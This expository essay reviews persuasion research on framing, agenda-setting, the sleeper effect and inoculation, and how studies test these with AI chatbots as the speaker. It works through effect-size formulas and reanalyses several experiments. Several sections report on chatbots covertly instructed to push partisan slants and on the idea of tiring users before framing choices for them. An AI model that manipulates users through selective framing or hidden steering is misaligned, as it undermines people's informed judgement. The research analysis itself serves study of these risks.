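# Framing, agenda-setting, the sleeper effect and inoculation in tests of AI influence

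## How persuasion is studied, and what it means for a finding to hold with AI

Persuasion research, which belongs partly to social psychology and partly to communication studies, examines how messages change people's beliefs, judgments and actions. Experimental work began during the Second World War, when the United States Army wanted to know how its films affected the soldiers who watched them. For most of the time since then, the speaker has been a person or an institution, such as a lecturer, a newspaper or a government. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same kinds of experiment with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the speaker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, are now more persuasive than expert humans in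 text conversation.

Persuading someone in a single conversation is only one kind of influence. Older research also describes framing, agenda-setting, the sleeper effect and inoculation. A model's skill in argument does not show whether any of these holds when the message comes from an AI system.

### Beliefs, attitudes and issue salience

A belief is a person's judgement of how likely it is that something has a certain property. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005), in *Attitudes*, the opening chapter of a standard handbook, separate the two by whether outside evidence could settle the matter. People can check that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but they cannot check in the same way whether a carbon tax is good. The boundary is soft, since liking something resembles believing that it is good, but the distinction is useful because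 a speaker can change one without changing the other. A listener may come to believe that the tax would cut emissions and still dislike it.

Beliefs also depend on each other. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2019), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, give a formula that grew out of the work of the psychologist William McGuire. If C is a conclusion and A is a premise that bears on it, then

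P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

Suppose a voter thinks it 60% likely that a congestion charge would cut traffic. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the charge is good for the city if it would cut traffic, and a 20% chance if it would not. Her belief that the charge is good for the city should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. A speaker who convinces her that the charge is 90% likely to cut traffic should raise that belief to 74% without arguing for it. People do not always combine probabilities this way, but the example shows why a test that measures only belief in the claim under discussion can miss part of the effect.

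Issue salience is how important or prominent an issue is in a person's mind. Pollsters usually measure it with a version of an old Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country. It can vary independently of attitude. For example, someone may strongly favour public ownership of the railways but never think of it on polling day.

Researchers care about attitudes partly because attitudes predict behaviour. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found an average correlation of 0.52 between the two. That is high for psychology, but nearly three quarters of the variation in behaviour remains unexplained.

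### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same definition but adds that the attempt must aim in a specified direction. Unintentional influence can also matter, but it is not persuasion in this sense. For example, editors may put crime on the front page all week without wanting to change anyone's mind about it, and a chatbot may stress one side of a question without being instructed to.

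Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), draws a similar line. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them have awkward cases. For example, defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target can hardly miss them.

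Framing is close to the line between persuasion and manipulation. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate is telling the truth, and she has to present the figure in some form. Some writers conclude that choosing the form deliberately therefore cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a packed train who cannot avoid bumping into people, and who takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that a deliberate act isn't excused because something like it was bound to happen, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which deliberate framings bypass a listener's reasoning.

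An attitude scale also can't distinguish good reasons from deceit, since either could produce the same eight-point rise. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from changes in what participants think and do. They call the measure of these changes persuasive efficacy, because participants may have responded to both sound arguments and manipulative cues.

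### The before-and-after experiment

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants state how far they agree with a claim, are randomly assigned to a message or a conversation, and then answer the same question again. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, talked by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political subject.

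A control group is needed because people's answers can change even without persuasion. People read the question more carefully the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment spreads these habits evenly across the groups, so any remaining difference between them is the effect of the persuasive conversation.

In an invented example, two groups of 20 people each start with an average agreement of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group rises by 1 point to 41 and the persuaded group by 9 points to 49, so the effect is 8 points. On this scale, researchers usually report that as 8 percentage points.

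The same unit is also used for shares of people. In a propaganda experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, about 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with a thesis, against 47% of those who had read a propaganda article written by humans. The difference is 23 percentage points, or 23 more people in every hundred. An average shift on a scale doesn't show how many people moved. An average of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight, or that one person in five moved by forty while the rest stayed put. It helps when researchers report both kinds of figure, as Hackenburg and colleagues do. They found that 48% of people who at first opposed the position supported it after talking with an AI.

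To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 25 points, the effect is 8 / 25, or 0.32 standard deviations, a ratio called Cohen's d. Small samples slightly exaggerate d, so researchers multiply it by roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants, to get Hedges' g. With 40 participants, g is 0.31, and with several thousand it is nearly identical to d.

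*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used Hedges' g to pool twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders. Some measured persuasion on five-point scales, some on 101-point scales and one by how often people complied. The pooled difference was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later models have surpassed that result.

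Effect sizes are harder to compare than they look because studies use different standard deviations and different control groups. Some researchers divide by the spread of people's attitudes and others by the spread of their changes, which is often smaller. If the changes in the example had a spread of 15 points, the same 8-point effect would be 0.53. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned towards one option, so the measured effect is what a conversation adds to the effect of slanted reading. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with an irrelevant one. The same model would presumably show a smaller effect in the Akbulut design.

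Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies of AI persuasion reduce it to a short-term change of attitude, whereas communication scholars treat it as a process that unfolds over time and can alter behaviour and how people look for information. They do not want to abandon randomised experiments, and I think they are right, because it is very hard to tell what caused a change without random assignment. But their criticism of the usual outcome measure is fair, and the four older findings show what that measure can miss.

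### Four findings and their origins

Framing changes how much weight people give to different considerations. A speaker can choose between logically equivalent descriptions of the same facts, such as 90% survival or 10% mortality (equivalence framing), or stress some true considerations over others (emphasis framing).

Agenda-setting changes which issues people consider important, regardless of their opinions on them. When the news media cover a subject more, their audiences tend to rate it as more important.

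In the sleeper effect, a discounting cue, such as a statement that the source is untrustworthy, at first weakens a message's persuasive effect, which then grows after a delay.

Inoculation changes people's resistance to later persuasion by warning them and showing them a weakened, refuted form of the argument or technique to come. Forewarning alone tells them only that someone will try to persuade them.

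A single attitude question at the end of a session can detect framing but little else on this list. For example, a voter may prefer one party on health and another on immigration. If agenda-setting makes immigration seem more urgent to her, her vote may change even though both attitudes stay the same. Communication researchers call this further step priming, which Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016) define in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* as the process by which a salient idea becomes the basis for judgement. Researchers have to measure attitudes at least twice after the message to detect a sleeper effect, and they have to follow the treatment with an attempt at persuasion to detect inoculation.

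The sleeper effect is the oldest of the four. Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist working for the US Army, first reported it from his research on how soldiers responded to Frank Capra's propaganda films *Why We Fight*. After the war, he and his colleagues at Yale broke persuasion down into who says what to whom, and divided a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. McGuire, who took his doctorate at Yale, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by reversing Hovland's question and asking how people might keep the beliefs they already had.

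Agenda-setting came out of journalism research. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news coverage. According to Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), their 1972 paper appealed to researchers frustrated with the prevailing view that the media had minimal effects.

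The term "framing" is ambiguous partly because it comes from two research traditions. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed around 1980 that people may reverse a choice when only the wording of the options changes. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, used the term more broadly in the 1990s. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of chatbots, summarises his theory as covering selective salience, causal emphasis, moral evaluation and theme. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that the term now covers so many media effects that it explains almost nothing. Separating the first kind, equivalence framing, from the second, emphasis framing, avoids the worst of this confusion.

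### What "replicates with AI" can mean

A report that one of these findings "replicates with AI" might be about any of three different things.

Saying that a persuasion finding holds with AI might mean that an AI speaker produces the effect in people. To test this, researchers have to randomly assign human participants to an AI speaker or a control condition. To test the stronger claim that the AI produces as large an effect as a person would, they also need a group with a human speaker.

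A finding might hold with AI in the sense that a language model shows the effect when it is the subject of the experiment. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 82 models that faced a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under the other. This large difference is about how models make decisions, and it isn't evidence that people change their minds when a model frames something for them.

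Or it might mean that a model can stand in for people who show the effect. A model could be sensitive to wording in its own choices and still simulate people badly, by getting the size of the effect wrong or by changing its answer where people would not. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would considerably increase environmentally friendly behaviour. Actual participants who received personalisation showed no significant change compared with those who did not.

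What follows is mainly about AI speakers and human listeners. There is a decent argument that the old findings should carry over, since the effects arise in the listener's memory and judgement and the listener is still a person. But much of the classic evidence comes from one-way messages such as films, articles and news coverage, whereas a chatbot answers back, and the listener's replies affect what it talks about next. People also form views about what kind of speaker the chatbot is. Wardle and colleagues draw on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and some participants dismissed it as a gullible machine that took anything in writing as true. Equivalence framing should therefore carry over most easily, because it needs only a choice of words. The sleeper effect is less likely to carry over, because it depends on what listeners think of the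 source and how long they remember it.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many developers and researchers use automated tests, in which a model plays the person to be persuaded (a simulated persuadee) or judges whether a message is manipulative. A judge that is sensitive to framing might grade two messages differently when they state the same facts. A simulated persuadee might be easier or harder to persuade than people are. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a human being actually changes their view. Finding out which way a simulation errs requires running the matching experiment with people.

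## Equivalence framing: the same facts in different words

Classic decision theory requires that a person's choice stay the same when one description is replaced by a logically equivalent one, such as 10% mortality by 90% survival. This principle is called description invariance. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that people systematically violate it.

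Researchers usually divide equivalence framing into three kinds, which the psychologists Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth proposed in 1998. Risky-choice framing presents a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and describes both as gains or both as losses. Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing positively or negatively, as when the surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate. Goal framing recommends an action by describing either the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. A dentist might say that people who floss keep more of their teeth, or that people who don't floss lose more of them.

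### The disease problem

The best-known example of risky-choice framing is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

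A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. It is reasonable to prefer either option, but the preference shouldn't depend on whether the text mentions survivors or deaths. In the original experiment, 72% of participants who read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risks to protect a gain but take risks to avoid a loss.

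The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. The gap between the two wordings fell from 50 percentage points to a little under 30. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and it was about the same size online and in the laboratory, and inside and outside the United States.

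The effect doesn't appear every time. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a decision about loosening COVID restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 points, which chance could easily produce. Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, it was about 20 points. That group is too small to settle the matter, but its larger gap casts some doubt on the explanation that the overall gap was small because people think harder about a danger they are living through. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from 2020. All were smaller than the original, but most were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues.

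A more basic objection is that readers may not treat the two wordings as equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap shrank from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included.

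The descriptions also differ in what they leave out. "Save 200" omits the 400 deaths, while the gamble beside it mentions both the good and the bad outcome. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 variants of such problems and found that changing which outcomes the text mentioned could amplify, eliminate or reverse the effect. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) replicated the results with 1,697 people and found that some framing effect remains even when both options are fully described. So part of the classic effect comes from selective omission and part from the wording itself, and a speaker who wants to exploit framing can use both.

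### The same problems from a chatbot

All of this evidence comes from written questionnaires. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) instead had a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, present the problems. They analysed the answers of 548 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom made one hypothetical choice.

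Before the choice, each participant had one of two conversations with the chatbot, assigned at random. In the simple one, the chatbot asked a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant liked pop music. In the demanding one, it described a series of options by comparing them with each other. For example, the third musician played as many shows as the second and earned half as much as the first. Participants had to say which option they preferred each time, and then memorise the details of the fourth. They rated this conversation as much more mentally demanding, by 0.85 standard deviations.

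The chatbot then changed the subject and presented one of three problems:

- **Risky choice.** An accident has stranded 100 people in a tunnel. One plan saves 25 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The alternative wording gives the same plans in deaths.
- **Attribute.** Two restaurants are 5 and 9 miles away by bus, and the farther one has a slightly better rating. The alternative wording gives the distances as 12 and 22 minutes.
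- **Goal.** Participants choose between a car and public transport for a 10-mile trip. One group also sees a note about how much carbon dioxide a commuter saves by giving up the car.

Only the tunnel problem is a clean test of gain and loss wording. The restaurant problem changes the unit of measurement and doesn't make either restaurant look better or worse. The note in the travel problem adds a fact that the other group doesn't see, which makes it closer to emphasis framing. The note's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the saving as 9 kilograms a day and more than 21,700 kilograms a year, but 9 kilograms a day is less than 3,300 kilograms a year.

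Pilli and Nallur report their results as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that chose a given option. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose it, h is 0.20, which by convention is a small effect. The original disease problem, with 72% against 22%, gives an h of 1.05. The same gap in percentage points gives a larger h near 0% or 100%. For example, 95% against 85% is also a 10-point gap, but h is 0.34.

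The reason for using arcsines is statistical. A sample estimate of a proportion is noisier when the true figure is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%, and the transformation roughly evens this out. As a result, the standard error of h, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, depends only on the sizes of the two groups:

SE = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

After the simple conversation, h was 0.205 for the tunnel problem, 0.225 for the travel problem and 0.291 for the restaurants, none of which was statistically significant. After the demanding conversation, h rose to 0.730 for the tunnel problem and 0.567 for the travel problem, both significant, but fell to 0.135 for the restaurants. If choices were split evenly overall, the tunnel problem would have gone from about 55% against 45% to about 68% against 32%.

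### Whether a demanding conversation strengthens framing

Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing, but their experiment is too small to support the claim. If they are right, a chatbot could make people easier to influence by tiring them out first.

The published 95% confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be. The 12 groups contained between 44 and 53 people each. With 44 in each of two groups, the standard error of h is √(1/44 + 1/44), or 0.21, so a 95% interval should extend about 0.42 on either side of the estimate. The published ones extend only about 0.21. The intervals also conflict with the published p-values. For the restaurants after the simple conversation, the interval runs from 0.093 to 0.489, which excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.158. If a 95% interval excludes zero, the p-value should be below 0.05.

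The difference in h between two conversations has a larger standard error than either value of h alone, because it combines the noise from all four groups. For the tunnel problem, this standard error is about 0.30. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z, which must exceed 1.96 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Problem | h, simple conversation | h, demanding conversation | Difference | Standard error | z |
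|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (tunnel) | 0.205 | 0.730 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| Goal (travel) | 0.225 | 0.567 | 0.342 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Attribute (restaurants) | 0.291 | 0.135 | −0.156 | 0.29 | −0.54 |

Pilli and Nallur give z-values of 3.53 and 2.29 for the first two rows, about twice the correct figures. With the correct standard error, neither difference is significant. Averaging the three problems gives a difference of 0.24 and a z of about 1.4.

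The claim could still be true. For the tunnel problem, the data are compatible with anything from a slight weakening (−0.06) to a very large strengthening (1.11). Pilli and Nallur also cite earlier laboratory work in which framing had more influence on people whose attention was occupied. They chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized framing effect within one kind of conversation, but comparing two such effects takes far more people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.525 would require about 114 people per group, and a difference half that size would require about four times as many.

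The framing effects after the demanding conversation remain after the correction. The z-value is 3.4 for the tunnel problem and 2.7 for the travel problem, although the travel result is less secure because Pilli and Nallur made six such comparisons. Averaged over both conversations, the effect for the tunnel problem is h = 0.47 (z = 3.1), in the same range as the effect for the disease problem in the replication by Klein and colleagues. This is decent evidence that gain and loss wording changes people's choices when a chatbot presents the options.

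A parallel experiment with 1,100 people gives another reason to doubt the effect of a demanding conversation. It tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. In one problem, participants divided a road-safety budget, and some of them read that one of the divisions was the current one. The bias was strong there, with an h of 0.779 after the simple conversation and 0.794 after the demanding one. It was also clear in a choice between academic jobs (0.463 and 0.577) but absent in a choice of investments (0.082 and 0.043). Pilli and Nallur's *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier study of the same three problems with 756 people, had found that a more complex task increased the bias in all three. In the larger experiment, the only sizeable increase was in the job problem, and even that was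 well within the range of chance.

Every participant received the problem from the chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether the same words would have influenced people more if they had come from a person or a printed form. The researchers also wrote both wordings in advance, whereas an ordinary chatbot generates its own, usually in reply to someone who has already described the problem.

### Gain and loss wording in a model's advice

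People who ask a chatbot for advice often supply the frame themselves. A patient might write that a treatment has a 60% chance of working, or that it has a 40% chance of failing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in wording changes the chatbot's advice.

The study used 240 scenarios about medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Each scenario had four versions, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, and each version had a gain wording, a loss wording and a more neutral wording, for 2,880 prompts in all. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to recommend for or against the action or answer "uncertain". Each prompt was sent separately, so two wordings never appeared side by side.

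The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o mini, the model behind Pilli and Nallur's chatbot. Complete reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the advice moved a single step towards caution under the loss wording. It went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681.

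Models can answer the same prompt differently, so some of the effect could be noise. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models repeatedly on more conversational versions of the prompts. Answers to the same wording disagreed about 7% of the time, and answers to opposite wordings about 34% of the time. Random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

The headline figure makes the shift in the models' judgement look larger than it was. With only three answers to choose from, a small change in judgement can move a borderline case into another category. On a five-point scale, the models rated the same action only 0.285 points riskier under the loss wording. Human raters who didn't know which wording had produced which answer saw a similar difference of 0.27 points. An ordinary chatbot reply also has room for qualifications, unlike a one-word recommendation. Still, the difference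 between "uncertain" and "no" may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to have an operation.

This means a user's own wording can come back as advice. Suppose a woman who is nervous about an operation tells a model that it has a 40% chance of failure, and the model advises against it. She now has what looks like a second opinion, and she becomes more confident in her doubts. But the model had no information that she lacked, and part of its answer came from her choice of words. Another patient with the same odds who wrote "a 60% chance of success" might be told that the case is uncertain.

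The loop also weakens an argument made by some decision researchers, that responding to frames can be sensible because speakers choose their words for a reason. A surgeon who mentions the deaths and not the survivors may be hinting that she has doubts. When a chatbot's caution comes from the patient's own phrasing, it gives the patient no such hint.

So far there is evidence only for the first half of this loop. Zhang and colleagues measured what the models recommended, but not whether anyone acted on it. To test the rest, researchers could give people the same facts in either gain or loss wording, then let a random half of each group consult a chatbot in their own words before deciding. If the gap in choices between the gain and loss groups were wider among those who consulted the chatbot, the chatbot would be amplifying the frame. A narrower gap would mean it was correcting the frame, which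 is quite possible for a model that restates the odds both ways.

Stating the odds both ways also reduces the framing effect in the model. When the prompt gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the recommendation changed in only 6.7% of cases, about the same as the random variation between identical prompts. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself and rely on those was less effective, and the recommendation changed in 22.8% of cases.

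Checking a model's statements for accuracy would not reveal any of this. "This treatment works for 60% of patients" and "this treatment fails for 40% of patients" are both true, so a fact-checker has to pass either one. Sentence-by-sentence checks also miss the problem when a reply mixes the two framings. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that surgery has an 88% survival rate and that 10% of patients die after radiotherapy. Both figures could be correct, and surgery may well sound safer, yet radiotherapy has the higher survival rate, at 90%. To catch this, a checker has to put both treatments in the same terms. To find out whether the model regularly mixes framings this way, the checker has to compare many replies and see whether survival rates tend to go with the treatment the model recommends.

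## Emphasis framing: which true considerations are stressed

A newspaper editor can build a story about a planned airport runway around jobs or noise, and either version can be accurate. Choosing between them is emphasis framing. The two stories contain different facts, unlike two wordings of the same survival rate, so readers who react to them differently aren't making a logical mistake.

In the best-known definition, from 1993, Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. The reference article *Framing Theory* quotes the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who describe emphasis frames as presenting "qualitatively different yet potentially relevant considerations". Both definitions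 allow for a speaker to influence an audience either by stressing something it already knows or by selecting facts it has never heard.

### How emphasis can reverse an opinion

Chong and Druckman explain emphasis framing with the expectancy-value model, which treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is a person's evaluation of the proposal on one consideration, such as how good or bad a runway would be for jobs. Each w is the weight she gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1.

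Suppose a resident rates the runway +3 for jobs and −2 for noise. She gives jobs a weight of 0.6 and noise a weight of 0.4, so her attitude is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2), or +1.0, and she is mildly in favour. After a conversation that keeps coming back to noise, her weights shift to 0.3 for jobs and 0.7 for noise. Her attitude is now 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2), or −0.5, and she is against the runway, although she expects as many jobs and as much noise as before. With these ratings, her attitude turns negative once the weight on jobs falls below 0.4.

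New information changes the evaluations instead. Suppose the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, but the resident learns that most of the jobs would go to staff transferred from another airport, and her rating for jobs drops from +3 to +0.5. Her attitude is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−2), which is also −0.5. A survey that measures only her support for the runway would record the same change in both cases.

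A message can also introduce a consideration that is new to her, such as a wetland on the site. Chong and Druckman allow that frames can work this way. Under stricter definitions, this is persuasion by information, and "framing" refers only to changes in weight.

### Why experiments confuse emphasis with information

Many framing experiments give one group an article about jobs and another an article about noise, then compare attitudes. The articles differ in the facts they contain as well as in what they stress. The review *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (2022) describes how experimenters place frames in different units of text. The more text they alter, the more the facts tend to change too.

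In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the report about free speech were more willing to allow such rallies than those who saw the report about public order. The reports used different footage and interviews, so the difference may have arisen because some viewers learned that violence was likely, not because they gave public order more weight. The researchers therefore also asked how important the competing values were, and found that the public-order report had made public order seem more important.

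A stricter design gives everyone the same facts and varies only the headline, the order or the amount of repetition. Even then, emphasis can itself be informative. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If an adviser she trusts keeps returning to noise, the resident may reasonably infer that it will be worse than she thought. Researchers therefore have to ask people how likely they think each consequence is and how much it matters to them, because the text alone doesn't show which has changed.

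### Competing frames

Participants in laboratory studies usually see one frame, but voters hear several, a situation researchers call competitive framing. If a second speaker stresses jobs as strongly as the first stressed noise, the resident may go back to weighing the two roughly as she did before, and her opinion may return to about where it started. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that people who heard both sides tended to choose the position that fit the values they already held.

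Whether opposing frames cancel out can depend on how strong each one is. In experiments published in 2007, Chong and Druckman first established how strong people found each frame. On a plan to limit urban growth, strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other, but a strong frame beat a weak one, and repetition did little to help the weak one.

This limits what can be concluded from tests with a single chatbot. A private chat has one persuader, and the user may not hear the other side until later, if at all. The chatbot experiments on framing so far have tested one slant at a time. To measure the effect of competing frames, researchers could assign people to a chatbot that stresses jobs, a chatbot that stresses noise, both in random order, or neither. If the people who talked to both ended up with views close to those of people who talked to neither, the frames would have cancelled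 each other out.

### Value-framed chatbots and defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether framing alone, without false claims or open partisanship, can change a policy preference. They analysed responses from 336 Americans who rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and rated it again. One chatbot argued for less spending, one argued for more, and one stayed neutral.

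Preferences fell by 0.44 points on average with the chatbot that argued for less spending, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The two persuasive chatbots therefore left people 0.63 points apart, or a little over half a standard deviation. The chatbot that argued for more spending also differed significantly from the neutral one, but the one that argued for less did not.

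The experiment doesn't isolate framing, however. The prompts instructed both persuasive chatbots to convince the user, and instructed the neutral one not to. Both persuasive prompts also appealed to fiscal conservatism, one through lower deficits and the other through avoiding excessive cuts, so they differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for. Wise and colleagues describe the factual content as constant, but the prompts contained no shared list of facts, and some liberals who came to favour more spending had learned about the military's role in infrastructure and technology. The chatbots also had no significant effect on preferences for spending on schools, crime prevention or other areas. If people had come to put more weight on thrift in general, those preferences would probably have changed at least somewhat.

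Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a message pushes people the other way. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more. So did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The researchers also count as backfire 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for more spending, but those 32 argued with it and kept their old position. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) moved away from the chatbot's position, while 37% moved towards it. Among liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot, 13% moved in that same direction away from more spending. These figures are better evidence of persuasion across political lines than of backfire.

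### Partisan chatbots and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary use, because participants chose what to ask. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants didn't know the model might be biased.

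In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a first budget to the model, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final budget. Democrats who talked with the conservative model raised veterans' services by 5.5 percentage points of the budget and public safety by 3.0, and cut education by 5.7 and welfare by 2.7. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, and cut public safety by 6.6 and veterans' services by 1.8.

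To find out how the models had done this, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations. The labels showed no significant difference between the three models in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition (p = 0.07), but a clear difference in framing (p ≤ 0.001). Compared with the neutral model, the conservative one focused more on security and safety, and the liberal one differed most on fairness and economics.

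This is what emphasis framing would look like, but it doesn't show that the frames caused the shift. A model that recommends more money for the police will naturally talk about safety, so the frame and the recommendation come together. Nearly half the participants in this task asked the model for its opinion, and some may have followed the advice without paying much attention to the reasons. Researchers could separate the effect of the frame from that of the recommendation by having the model recommend the same budget to everyone and randomising whether it justifies the figures by safety, fairness or economic growth.

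The other task shows the role of information more clearly. Participants discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve) or the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law). About 81% of the opening messages asked what the subject was. Democrats who talked with the conservative model became more favourable to conservative positions than those who talked with the neutral one, and the result held among participants who had known nothing about the subject. These participants had few considerations to reweight, so they were forming an opinion from whatever information the model gave them.

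### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now show AI summaries to people who, unlike chatbot users, haven't asked for an AI's answer. These summaries appear above results that people might otherwise have read for themselves. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no summary, and the rest had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

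Compared with no summary, a summary of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and a summary of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Two people who ran the same search could therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart if they saw different summaries. The harm summaries also reduced people's intention to act (by 0.21) and their support for related policies (by 0.23). The benefit summaries had no significant effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17.

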